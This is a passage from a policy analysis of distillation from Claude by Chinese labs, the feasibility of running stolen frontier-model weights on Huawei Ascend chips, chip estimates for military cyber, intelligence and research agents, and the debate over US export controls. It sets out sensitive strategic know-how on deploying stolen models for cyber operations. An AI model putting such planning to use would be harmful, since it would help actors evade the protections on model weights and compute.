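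Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the most disputed case. The agencies say Moonshot trained it on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Lambert thinks Fable probably came out too late to matter. When K3 appeared on July 16, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said Fable's predecessor, Opus 4.8, was at the frontier "just weeks ago". Still, Moonshot could have collected Fable data quickly and added it late in post-training. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, according to Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Claude clearly contributed but was far from the only factor. He notes that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index lies exactly on the existing Chinese trend. But scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*,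 calls K3 a noticeable jump over earlier Chinese flagships on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. K3 is also nearly twice the size of V4-Pro, so neither result shows how much any Fable data helped.

K3 may also have copied some abilities better than others. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks such as developing exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained it mostly on Claude's answers about other subjects. This is plausible, because a distiller can train only on answers to questions that it asked and the teacher model didn't refuse. But GLM-5.2 doesn't show the same weakness, although the agencies accuse Z.AI of distillation too. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with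 a February 2026 model on cyber abilities, and with a model two months older overall.

### The computing a distiller needs

Training on the collected text takes little computing. If a company fine-tuned a model of K3's size (104 billion active parameters) on all of the 150 to 400 billion tokens that Lambert estimates for the February campaigns, it would need 0.9 to 2.5 × 10²³ operations, at most about 1% of Cunningham's estimate for K3's pre-training. At the training speed Cunningham assumes, 1,000 Ascend 950DTs would finish in 10 to 25 days.

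Lambert describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, since the American company's chips generate the text. The saving is modest for 400 billion tokens, which 1,000 Ascend 910Cs could generate in about two and a half days at the rate Huawei measured for R1. The distiller mainly gains text that is better than its own model could write.

The expensive parts of building a distilled model are pre-training the base model and running reinforcement learning after distillation. In reinforcement learning, the student has to learn from its own answers, so the company can't buy them, but Ascends are fairly well suited to generating them. A distiller can skip pre-training by starting from an open model such as V4-Pro, which the Shenzhen team post-trained on about 1,000 Ascend 910Cs. A university or government laboratory could afford a project of that size, and *Chinese Research Details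 Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes research in that direction.

Staying close to the frontier takes much more computing power, because each American generation may require a larger pre-trained model. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it loses all access to computing abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes the delay of Z.AI's GLM-5.5 to both the new American rules on overseas data centers and tighter blocks on distillation. The two coincided, so it is unclear which contributed more to the delay.

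### No publicly confirmed theft of frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no company or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. Meta's first Llama model spread online without permission in 2023, but Meta had already been sharing its weights with researchers. Politicians often also use "steal" for distillation. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says in a report on China's AI industry that it uses the word in a "broader strategic sense". The report's executive summary lists eight findings, including ones on chip smuggling and the extraction of abilities from American models, but none on stolen weights.

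The lack of a confirmed case is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* judges it unlikely that DeepSeek stole weights, because there were no secondary signs of theft. It adds that probably only the victim would notice such a theft, and that the victim might keep quiet for commercial or security reasons.

No public evidence shows a stolen American model running on Ascend chips. The expectation that one could run on them is an inference from R1, V4, M4 and other models whose developers published the weights or worked with the chipmaker.

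### Why a stolen model would be harder to serve than DeepSeek V4

American developers rarely disclose how large their models are. scaling01 gives 1.8 trillion parameters for the original GPT-4, a widely repeated estimate that OpenAI has never confirmed. That model dates from 2023, so its size is a poor guide to the size of current ones. Liang Wenfeng reportedly put the largest models at about 800 billion active parameters. Such a model would have about 14.5 trillion parameters in total if its ratio of total to active parameters matched R1's, or about 21.5 trillion if it matched K3's. A less sparse model could have far fewer. The table shows how many 96 GB Ascend 950DTs it would take just to hold the weights.

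| Model | Total parameters | 4 bits per weight | 8 bits | 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (unconfirmed estimate) | 1.8 trillion | 10 | 19 | 38 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 15 | 30 | 59 |
| 800 billion active, R1's ratio | 14.5 trillion | 76 | 152 | 303 |
| 800 billion active, K3's ratio | 21.5 trillion | 112 | 224 | 448 |

Even the largest of these would fit easily in one of Huawei's new supernodes, which can join up to 8,192 chips. A large model would not have to be slow, because each added chip also adds memory bandwidth. A 950DT takes 24 milliseconds to read 96 GB of a model, however large the whole model is, so each user could receive up to about 40 tokens a second before network delays. The main drawback of a larger model is that the same chips would serve fewer people. A model with 800 billion active parameters would need 16 seconds of one chip's time, at its full 8-bit rating,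 to process 10,000 new input tokens, while K3 would need about two seconds.

A stolen model's architecture could cause more trouble than its size. The weights don't include the program that combines them, so a thief who didn't get that program would have to reconstruct it. Mistakes in the reconstruction can be hard to notice. Nvidia's serving program corrupted V4's output for more than a week, even though DeepSeek had published a description of the model. The original serving code would run only on American chips, so even a thief who had it would need fast kernels for any operation that Huawei's software doesn't cover. The original developer may also have chosen the number and size of the experts to fit American chips, which could leave many of an Ascend's cores idle.

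Long inputs add to the difficulty if the model's cache is large. K3 accepts up to a million tokens, and leading American models have similar limits. With a cache like Llama 3 70B's, an input that long would take up about 330 GB for a single user, which would require four 96 GB chips to hold. American developers probably use more compact caches, but they seldom publish the details. V4's cache is unusually small. The weights may also be in a format that Ascends can't calculate in, such as NVFP4, in which case the holder would have to convert them.

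### How long it might take to adapt one

Chinese chips could run V4 and M4 on release, but the developers and chipmakers had prepared in advance. A thief's engineers couldn't prepare this way unless they knew the model's design beforehand.

AMD's experience with V4 is a better guide. Its engineers needed 26 days to make the model reasonably fast, even with DeepSeek's published description and mature tools. Yu, working alone with older Ascend chips, got V4-Flash running correctly, but it stayed slow and unstable. A strong team with Huawei's help could perhaps get a stolen model working within weeks and make it efficient within a few months. That is a guess, since nobody has published an account of adapting a large model without its developer's cooperation.

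AI agents should shorten the work, because a program can automatically check whether a new kernel gives the right result and runs faster. But the Shenzhen team's agent sped up attention kernels that already worked, which is easier than writing every missing kernel for an unfamiliar model. The whole system would also still need testing under load on real chips, where Yu found many of the faults.

The time matters because a stolen model loses its advantage as other models catch up. If open-weight models continue to trail closed ones by about four months, a thief who took a model on its release day and spent two months adapting it would have roughly two months before an open model matched it overall. If the delay was longer than four months, an open model that already ran well on Ascends would probably be the better choice for most work. The thief would have longer if the stolen model was still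 unreleased, or if the thief wanted an ability that open models lack, such as the cyber skills in which K3 trailed.

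## How many domestic chips intelligence and military users would need

China's military and intelligence agencies have the strongest reasons to run a stolen model in secret, and they would have far fewer users than a company that serves the public. Public records give some idea of which models and chips the agencies want, but not how many chips they have, so any estimate of how many they would need has to start from assumptions about their workload.

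### Evidence of military and intelligence use

Researchers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, already train small models on the output of American ones. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on July 31, based this finding on more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one case, researchers in PLA Unit 96941, which handles military intelligence and cyber warfare, had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code. They then trained a Chinese model on the summaries so that it could run entirely inside military networks, according to AsiaOne's fuller copy of the article, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences used distillation to fit a target-recognition model onto tactical hardware in simulated naval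 operations. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and a model small enough to fit on a drone doesn't need a data center. The papers are good evidence that the military wants the capabilities of American models, but they don't show it running anything close to the frontier.

Purchasing notices are better evidence of which large models the military uses. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of notices over six months that asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. The PLA's purchasing site posts around 25,000 notices a day, so these were a tiny share. Reuters saw a dozen tenders that indicated DeepSeek use and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to Taipei Times (2025).

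The notices cover a wide range of work. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick) describes a unit that wanted a DeepSeek system to translate documents, extract key information and compare images. Other units wanted DeepSeek for controlling groups of unmanned vehicles, for propaganda and for a cyber range, a network on which staff practice attack and defense. In November 2026, two committees of the US House of Representatives published similar findings. *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) reports that the committees cited a request to run Zhipu's GLM models on a military office network but identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

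The military buys both Chinese and American chips for this work. Cheung and Lau report that Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company whose AI hardware relies mainly on Huawei's processors and Ascend chips, has won defense contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. But over a two-year period, Reuters found 35 patent filings from military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 and 15 that mentioned Ascend chips. The researchers may have been using older equipment, since the A100 was legal to export to China until 2022.

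Most of the known orders are small:

- In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100s to run modest versions of DeepSeek and Qwen, McFaul and Bresnick report.
- In January 2024 a cyber unit asked for four servers with A100s, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026).
- The largest contract in more than 3,800 records was for a cluster of 474 servers, worth about $55 million, according to WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026). With eight accelerators in each server, that would be about 3,800 chips.

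These records show what units requested and what suppliers agreed to provide, but not what they delivered. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) covers more than 9,000 requests from 2023 and 2024, but excludes classified documents. A project to run a stolen frontier model would almost certainly be classified, so the small public orders are weak evidence about its size.

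There is less evidence about the intelligence agencies' own computing. On November 21, 2026, *The New York Times* reported that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency, had spent at least two years trying to get advanced chips despite Western export restrictions. A working group under the minister, Chen Yixin, helped Chinese companies acquire and smuggle chips and collected intelligence on the industry, according to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026). *China's Spy Agency Ran a Secret Two-Year Campaign* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the newspaper relied on serving and former officials from Asia, the United States and Europe. On November 20, the *Times* had reported that about $3.6 billion in Chinese government funding passed through a network of companies with indirect links to military suppliers. Some of the money paid for data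 centers that received Nvidia chips, but the available research didn't establish whether the military had used them. China has called the related espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

The ministry's campaign suggests that Chinese officials think the country is short of advanced chips. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, told *The New York Times* that China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications "with millions to spare". Nvidia has a commercial interest in saying so, but both can be true, because the ministry was helping companies, which need far more chips to train and serve commercial models than a military needs to run a finished one.

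### From one copy to a fleet

Memory determines the minimum number of chips. A version of DeepSeek's V4-Pro with 4-bit weights needs at least two servers, or 16 chips, to leave room for users' caches. A model of the size Liang Wenfeng reportedly described might need 76 to 112 chips just to hold its weights. An agency would also want a second copy in case the first failed.

Beyond that minimum, the size of the fleet depends on how much text the model handles:

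chips needed = tokens per day ÷ tokens per chip per day

Cunningham estimates that 16,000 Ascends running V4-Pro could handle 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day in practice, or about 190 to 300 million per chip. An AI agent might use 50 million tokens a day if it took 500 steps of 100,000 tokens each. That is about one step every three minutes around the clock, and 100,000 tokens is close to the average input in DeepSeek's published traffic. The 16,000 chips could then support 62,000 to 96,000 agents, or four to six per chip. If the model needed five times as much chip time per token, they could support 12,000 to 19,000.

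Most of these 50 million tokens are cached input. At the 97.2% cache hit rate in DeepSeek's traffic, an agent that writes 1,000 tokens at each step handles about 1.9 million new tokens a day. Because Cunningham's estimate applies best to new tokens, it could understate the number of agents by a factor of up to 26. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Agents that 16,000 Ascends could support |
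|---|---|
| 50 million tokens per agent per day | 62,000–96,000 |
| Each token costs five times as much | 12,000–19,000 |
| Each agent takes a step every 35 seconds | 12,000–19,000 |
| Both of these changes | 2,500–3,800 |
| 50 million tokens, but cached ones cost nothing | 1.6–2.5 million |

The last row is an upper limit, because cached tokens still take some chip time.

The size of the model's cache determines how close an operator could get to that limit. If the cache were as large per token as Llama 3 70B's, a 950DT would need 8 milliseconds per new token to reread the cache for a 100,000-token history. An agent that took a step every 35 seconds and wrote 1,000 tokens each time would keep the chip busy for more than five hours a day on rereading alone. At most 69,000 such agents could share 16,000 chips, even if all the other work took no time.

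### Three uses compared with Huawei's output

The table applies the formula to intelligence analysis, cyber operations and automated research. It assumes cached tokens take as much compute as uncached ones, so the figures for agents are probably too high. The last column compares the chips needed for a model that takes five times as much compute to run as V4-Pro with the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

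| Use | Tokens a day | Ascends for V4-Pro | Ascends for a model five times as costly | Share of 2026 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 analysts, 50 questions each | 105 billion | 350–540 | 1,800–2,700 | 0.1–0.2% |
| Translating 1 million documents | 10 billion | 33–52 | 170–260 | less than 0.02% |
| 10,000 agents in cyber operations | 2.5 trillion | 8,300–12,900 | 42,000–65,000 | 3–4% |
| 100,000 agents in research | 25 trillion | 83,000–129,000 | 420,000–650,000 | 28–43% |

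#### Analysis and translation

In the table, each analyst's question includes 20,000 tokens of source material and gets a 1,000-token answer. The number of analysts is a deliberately high guess. Even so, one or two of Huawei's 384-chip supernodes would be enough to run V4-Pro for all of them.

The translation estimate assumes that each document has 5,000 input tokens and 5,000 output tokens. A general average speed could be misleading when half of the tokens are output, but the speeds Huawei measured when serving DeepSeek's R1 on the older Ascend 910C also give about 40 chips, 10 to process the input and 30 to generate the output.

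Sorting raw material would take more chips. PLA patent applications describe using generative AI to write reports from public sources and process satellite images and data about events, according to Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes*. Suppose an agency had a model read a billion intercepted 200-token messages a day and write a 20-token label for each. Caching would help little, because every message is new. V4-Pro would need about 730 to 1,100 chips for this. Cunningham's figures for a fleet running mostly the smaller V4-Flash imply 210 to 320. An agency would probably use a small model for the first pass and save the better one for messages that looked important.

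China can therefore run a copied model for its analysts with a negligible share of its chips, even if the estimates are ten times too low.

#### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are a more likely reason to steal a model, since open models such as Kimi K3 trail frontier models in cyber capabilities. The Cyberspace Force, which handles cyber warfare, bought more American AI technology than any other PLA service branch in WireScreen's records.

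The table assumes 10,000 agents running all day, each taking a step every 35 seconds and using 250 million tokens a day. With V4-Pro, they would need 8,300 to 12,900 Ascend chips, up to about four-fifths of DeepSeek's reported allocation. With the more compute-intensive model, they would need 42,000 to 65,000, or 13% to 20% of the 320,000 950DTs that Epoch AI expects in 2026. Companies would notice losing that many chips, but a government that gave the work priority could obtain them.

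A smaller operation of a thousand agents would be much easier to supply, needing at most 1,300 chips with V4-Pro or 6,500 with the more compute-intensive model. The damage the agents could do depends on their skill, their targets' defenses and how many people supervise them, as well as on their number.

#### Automated research

Large-scale research is the use most likely to be limited by China's chip shortage. Engineers already use DeepSeek on a small scale. A senior designer at the Shenyang institute behind some of China's fighter jets said his team was using it in aeronautical research, according to Cheung and Lau.

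The table assumes 100,000 agents working as intensively as those in cyber operations. With the more compute-intensive model, they would need more 950DTs than Huawei is expected to make in 2026, possibly twice as many. A million agents would need 4.2 to 6.5 million chips, or about three to four years of Huawei's total Ascend output at the 2026 rate.

Caching could change this conclusion. If cached tokens took no computing power, 100,000 agents would need only 3,200 to 4,900 chips with V4-Pro and 16,000 to 25,000 with the more compute-intensive model. But none of these estimates includes the computing power that research agents need to run simulations, test their code and, if they are trying to build a better AI model, train experimental versions.

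### What the arithmetic leaves out

The estimates assume that all users share one large, steadily busy fleet, but military users often work on separate networks. Most of the requests McFaul and Bresnick reviewed were for chips that a unit would install on its own premises. The PLA has also explored using models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax on isolated internal networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026).

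Each isolated network needs its own copy of the model, however few people use it. If 500 networks each had a 16-chip copy of V4-Pro, they would need 8,000 chips, though 540 chips in one place could serve the same analysts. If each copy took 112 chips, the total would be 56,000. Most of those chips would be idle most of the time, so many units would settle for a smaller model. A compressed V4-Flash fits on one server with eight older Ascends, so 500 copies would take 4,000 of these older chips, which are of little use for training.

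Each additional copy of stolen weights also raises the risk that the theft will become known. An agency could reduce this risk by keeping the model at one or two heavily guarded sites and giving only a few users a secure connection. This would require fewer chips, but most of the military would have no access to the model.

Demand also varies over the day. If analysts ask all their questions within eight hours, the fleet has to be three times as large as it would be if demand were spread evenly over 24 hours, unless work that can wait, such as translating documents, can be done at night. A crisis could produce a much higher peak. Faster answers also require more chips, up to 3.6 times as many in Huawei's tests with R1. Covering for chips that fail or are under repair might require another fifth.

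Together, the three adjustments multiply the number of chips needed for analysts by 13, from 350–540 to about 4,500–7,000. That is still less than 0.5% of Huawei's 2026 output. Agents that work around the clock need little of this extra capacity because their demand has no daily peak and they can work with slower answers.

China could have enough chips nationally and still lack them where the government needs them. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* describes shortages of computing infrastructure and energy in many regions as a bottleneck for AI in public services. A service also has to be dependable, and Cheung and Lau found that Chinese defense researchers complained of uneven response times from DeepSeek's models and of results that were hard to reproduce when networks were under stress. More chips would help with response times but wouldn't necessarily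 make results easier to reproduce.

### Renting or requisitioning commercial chips

The Chinese state can rent some of the chips it uses instead of buying them. The PLA's logistics force has signed a framework contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) to rent GPU time from Paratera, a commercial provider, according to WireScreen. At an assumed price of 15 yuan per GPU-hour, this would rent about 150 chips for a year. Renting lets a military unit run jobs in a civilian data center without taking delivery of any hardware, so export officials have no shipment to that unit to trace.

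The state could also requisition chips under the National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010, which allows it to take civilian resources, with compensation, after it orders a mobilization. The National Intelligence Law of 2017, which applies without a mobilization, requires organizations to support and cooperate with intelligence work. The state is not publicly known to have used either law to take over AI chips. It may seldom need to, since officials can ask a company for capacity or give an agency priority in Huawei's order book.

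Several civilian fleets would be large enough for the analysis and cyber uses. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* reports that Shenzhen has announced a cluster of 10,000 Ascends and that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 on 50,000 Chinese chips. Global Times' *Can China’s chips power its AI boom?* (2026) reports that state-owned China Telecom recently invited bids for an estimated 5,248 AI servers, which would hold about 42,000 chips at eight per server. DeepSeek's planned site in Inner Mongolia would hold more chips than all three combined.

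Taking over a fleet that already serves a large model would save an agency months of work on networks and cooling. The agency would still need kernels for the copied model. For classified work, it would also have to cut the site off from the internet and vet or replace the company's staff. These steps would be hard to hide from customers who lost their service.

Requisition is also expensive, even if the state pays no compensation. DeepSeek's figures imply that a 950DT earns $17.60 an hour, so diverting 12,900 of them to cyber operations would cost their owner about $5.5 million a day in lost revenue. China could bear that for a long time. But large-scale research with a costly model would need 420,000 to 650,000 chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the first half of 2026, so the state would have to take roughly half a year's deliveries from the companies that develop the models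 its own military uses.

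## The argument over chip controls once a model has been copied

China probably has enough chips to run a copied frontier model for its intelligence analysts and for a sizable cyber operation, but perhaps not for research by 100,000 agents or more. People who accept these estimates can still disagree about whether US chip controls matter after a theft, because some are thinking of uses that need many copies of the model and others of what a single copy could do. They also disagree about whether the controls are helping Huawei improve.

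### Costs that a thief still has to pay

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, argues in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that a model is less worth stealing if it is expensive to run. The essay was published a few months after OpenAI introduced o1, a model that gives better answers when it generates more reasoning first. Ord imagines that developers stop getting much out of larger pre-training runs and instead use 100 times as much computing on each answer. The same chips could then handle only 1% as many tasks. A thief would avoid the cost of training but still have to pay for inference, which at the scale of today's leading services would cost much more than training the model did.

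By the usual count, pre-training takes three times as many operations per token as inference, so inference has used as much computing as pre-training once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For a model trained on 35 trillion tokens, that is 105 trillion. DeepSeek said in October 2026 that one of its clusters was handling 155 trillion tokens a day. If 97.2% of them came from the cache, as in its published traffic, about 4.3 trillion were new. At that rate, inference would overtake pre-training in 24 days, whatever the size of the model. A thief also skips the experiments that precede the final training run. If the whole program takes five times as much computing as that run, inference would take about four months to match it.

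Chips also affect how good the answers are. Ord suggests a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ten times as much inference improves performance about as much as five times the pre-training (10^0.7 ≈ 5). If two countries had the same weights but one could run only a tenth as much inference per task, its copy would perform like a model with about a fifth of the pre-training. A forum post, *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, similarly argues that even after a state steals a frontier model, the country with the most chips and power might still outcompete the other.

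The argument so far concerns what Ord calls inference at deployment, the computing a model uses to answer its users. Developers also use inference during training, when they use a lot of computing to produce good answers and then train the next model to produce similar ones with less. The resulting improvement is stored in the weights, so someone who steals them gets it without repeating that computing.

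Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the AI company DeepMind. Its neural network played 25,000 games against itself, choosing each move with a compute-intensive search through possible continuations. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had found, and repeated the cycle for 40 days. With search, the final version had a rating of 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, its rating was still 3,055, which is professional level. Someone who stole the network could have run a professional-level player with very little computing power, but would have needed more to run the search that made it superhuman.

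Ord expects developers of language models to use inference in both ways. In a comment on the forum post, the writer Gwern argues that much of the point of a model like o1 is to generate training data for its successor. Extra inference raises a model's scores immediately, but the gains soon level off, and further progress requires a smarter model. If Gwern is right, more of the value ends up in the weights, which makes them more attractive to steal.

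Ord's wording became more cautious during 2025. The abstract of the February essay said that rapid growth of inference at deployment would "lower the importance" of securing model weights. A revised version for the research center GovAI, Ord's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), changed this to "somewhat lower". The revised version also predicts that chip controls would be less effective at controlling the spread of AI, because more companies can supply inference than can supply a large training cluster. China's experience with the Ascend 950DT supports that prediction. Ord's argument shows that chips still matter after a model is stolen, but controls on them help only while China is short of chips for inference, the use for which its own chips are most competitive.

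### Harm from the first copy

The revised version also adds an exception for someone who wants a few very good answers, such as information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons, because that person doesn't have to run a model at scale. Growth in inference could make this misuse easier, since the person can use a lot of compute on a few tasks to get the necessary performance from a weaker model.

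Chip controls do little against harm that follows from a single success, but more against harm that grows with each additional running copy of the model. An agency that sorts intercepted messages learns more with each message it reads, so with half the chips it gets roughly half the intelligence. Cyber operations involve both kinds of harm. One agent may find a flaw that the attacker can use against every organization running the same software, but maintaining thousands of separate intrusions takes many agents.

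Even when one success is enough, the number of chips can matter if success is unlikely. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table shows what happens if controls cut the number of attempts from 10,000 to 1,000.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | With 10,000 attempts | With 1,000 attempts |
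|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 0.1% |

The cut makes no difference if the model is good at the task, but it matters a great deal if the model can barely do the task. Better models move tasks up the table, so controls lose their effect on a given task as the models that thieves can steal improve. The calculation also assumes that the holder can tell which attempt worked. If checking takes a laboratory or a test range, the number of chips may not be the limit.

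A state can easily find the chips for a single copy. V4-Pro runs on 16 chips, and even the largest model that Liang Wenfeng reportedly described would fit on fewer than 500 Huawei chips. US rules aren't meant to prevent use on this scale. The November 2026 rule on remote access applies only when a data center, or a linked group of them, provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster. That is about 760 Nvidia H200s, roughly enough to run V4-Pro for a thousand busy cyber agents. The threshold shows that the rule targets large users, though a thief might prefer not to put stolen weights in a foreign data center anyway.

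Cost is a greater obstacle for terrorists than for states. According to the forum post, a terrorist group would struggle to pay for much output from a stolen frontier model, since OpenAI's o3 at its highest setting cost about $3,000 per task on one benchmark. But inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, according to the same post. At that rate, the obstacle is temporary, since the same task would cost about $3 after three years.

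The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can’t Export Control the Future* argues that the debate overstates the long-term importance of controls on computing power as models spread. It puts more weight on safeguards where people use AI, such as controls on cloud services, identity checks and monitoring. Those safeguards work while a company hosts the model, but a thief who runs stolen weights on private chips bypasses them all. For harms that need few copies, the alternatives are therefore to protect the weights better and to strengthen the defenses of likely targets.

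### A copied model ages

A stolen model also loses value as other models improve. In the Forethought essay, Ord estimates that the cost of training a GPT-4-level model falls about fourfold a year because of better algorithms and chips. If that continued, a theft that saved $100 million on the first day would save only about $6 million two years later.

To stay near the frontier, the holder of a copied model has to train a successor or copy a newer model. Chinese chips are furthest behind in training, and McGuire reports that the computing needed for a frontier training run has grown by an average of 4.2 times a year since 2018. Chip controls therefore limit what someone who steals only once can do next. They are less of an obstacle to a company that can distill each new American model, and they don't prevent harm done while the stolen model is still new.

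### Whether controls speed up China's own chips

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that the controls would defeat their own purpose. His argument extends the case for H20 sales to all chip controls. In his view, shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei more revenue and more customers to find faults in its software, and gives Beijing a stronger reason to subsidize the whole industry. Eventually China would no longer need American chips, and Huawei could compete with Nvidia in other countries too. The argument could be right even though Nvidia stood to gain from the policy Huang favored.

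McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, replies that Huawei is limited by manufacturing technology and memory, which extra demand doesn't fix, and was never held back by a lack of customers. McGuire expects China's output of computing power to grow at a steady pace while its demand grows exponentially, so the shortage should get worse. Selling China chips would relieve it. McGuire estimates that 3 million H200s in 2026 would have given China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

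Later events have weakened one part of McGuire's case. In December 2025, McGuire thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the H20 as a negotiating tactic, to get permission to buy better chips. Washington then approved the much stronger H200, and Beijing kept most of those out too. In *AI and the American Dream*, testimony to a US Senate committee, Feith (2026) suggests that some Chinese officials may be holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and that others want to make Chinese developers rely on Huawei. The second motive is a simpler explanation for both refusals.

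If Beijing wants Chinese chips whatever Washington does, the controls can't be the main cause of that policy. Feith, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, points out that China built up its high-speed rail, solar, battery and electric car industries without facing comparable American controls. Feith thinks selling China more chips would subsidize its drive for self-reliance. These examples are a good answer to the claim that controls created the drive, but they are also successes of Chinese industrial policy, so they give little reason to expect that it will fail in chips. Feith's argument that it will fail there rests on the tools and know-how that the controls withhold.

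Epoch AI concedes more to Huang's side. It describes a possible "flywheel" in which scarcity makes Chinese developers tailor their software to the hardware, while export controls push more of their work onto Huawei's Ascend chips. That work exposes bottlenecks for Huawei to fix and gives it an early look at new model designs. Better chips and software then help the developers build better models. Nvidia gained much of its software advantage by working with frontier developers in the same way. Huawei has also made the Ascend 950 easier to program by using some of the chip's area to support the style of parallel execution that CUDA is built on.

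Epoch AI thinks this process has only begun and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can. It doesn't expect Huawei to catch up by 2030, even if Huawei's software matures.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that controls have sped up China's progress in software and slowed it in hardware. DeepSeek's engineers got nearly all of the available speed out of Huawei's 950DT in prefill, and they had a strong incentive to do so because they couldn't buy enough Nvidia chips. But better kernels don't increase the supply of HBM. How the two effects balance depends on the task. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT and $40,000 for an Nvidia B300, which has twice the memory bandwidth. At those prices, the two chips offer the same bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar. Huawei's chips are therefore closest to replacing Nvidia's in decode,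 which the holder of a copied model needs most, and much further from doing so in training.

Nobody can observe how Huawei would have developed without the controls, so their total effect on substitution remains uncertain. Removing the controls now wouldn't undo whatever effect they had, because the Ascend software already exists and anyone can download much of it.

### Finished chips, memory and chipmaking equipment

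"Chip controls" covers three kinds of control that work on different timescales. Feith distinguishes finished chips, which give China computing power now, from manufacturing equipment, which lets it make its own chips later. Controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) work on a timescale between those two.

| Control | What it limits | When it affects inference | Main ways around it |
|---|---|---|---|
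| Finished chips | imports from Nvidia and AMD | at once | smuggling, renting chips abroad |
| HBM | Chinese-made chips with fast memory | as stockpiles run out | smuggling, slower memory, Chinese HBM |
| Chipmaking equipment | Chinese production of HBM and logic dies | over several years | older machines, Japanese and Dutch suppliers |

Controls on finished chips reduce the total that China has, but they don't limit how many it can make. Smugglers also evade them. Feith cites an estimate that they had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median would be about a third of China's computing power at the time, and three-quarters as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. Holders of a copied model could use these chips for inference, but the controls matter more for training, where China has no comparable substitute.

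The shortage of HBM most directly limits domestic inference capacity in 2026. SMIC can make more logic dies than Huawei can match with fast memory, so if the United States lifted only the HBM controls, Huawei could turn spare logic capacity into Ascends fairly quickly. Lifting only the controls on SMIC's equipment would do much less in the short run. The 950PR gets around the shortage by using slower memory, which works for prefill but much less well for decode.

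How long the HBM shortage lasts depends on equipment. China will need less foreign HBM as CXMT's production grows, but CXMT needs machines to etch, fill and stack memory dies. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main constraint to start to shift from memory supply to the weakness of each chip by 2028. That weakness also results from limited equipment, because SMIC can't buy extreme-ultraviolet machines. The United States has coordinated the ban on those machines with the Netherlands since 2019, and Feith considers it the clearest success of the controls.

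Other equipment is easier to get. Feith says Chinese companies still buy enormous amounts from Japanese and Dutch suppliers, and from American ones that export from other countries. The MATCH Act, a bill before the Senate when Feith testified in June 2026, would press allies to adopt the same limits. It would also let the US government use its authority over foreign products that contain American technology.

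Huawei's long-term plan, which it calls LogicFolding, is to stack two layers of logic so that a chip has more transistors without finer printing. Export controls mostly don't cover the machines that bond the layers, according to Epoch AI. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. But Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend chip until 2030, and stacking large, hot AI dies is much harder than stacking the phone chips it is starting with.

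A government that wanted to limit how many copies of a stolen model China could run would achieve the most by keeping high-bandwidth memory (HBM) scarce, which increasingly means restricting the machines that make it. Stopping sales of finished chips works faster but doesn't reduce China's capacity to make its own HBM.

### Controlling the weights directly

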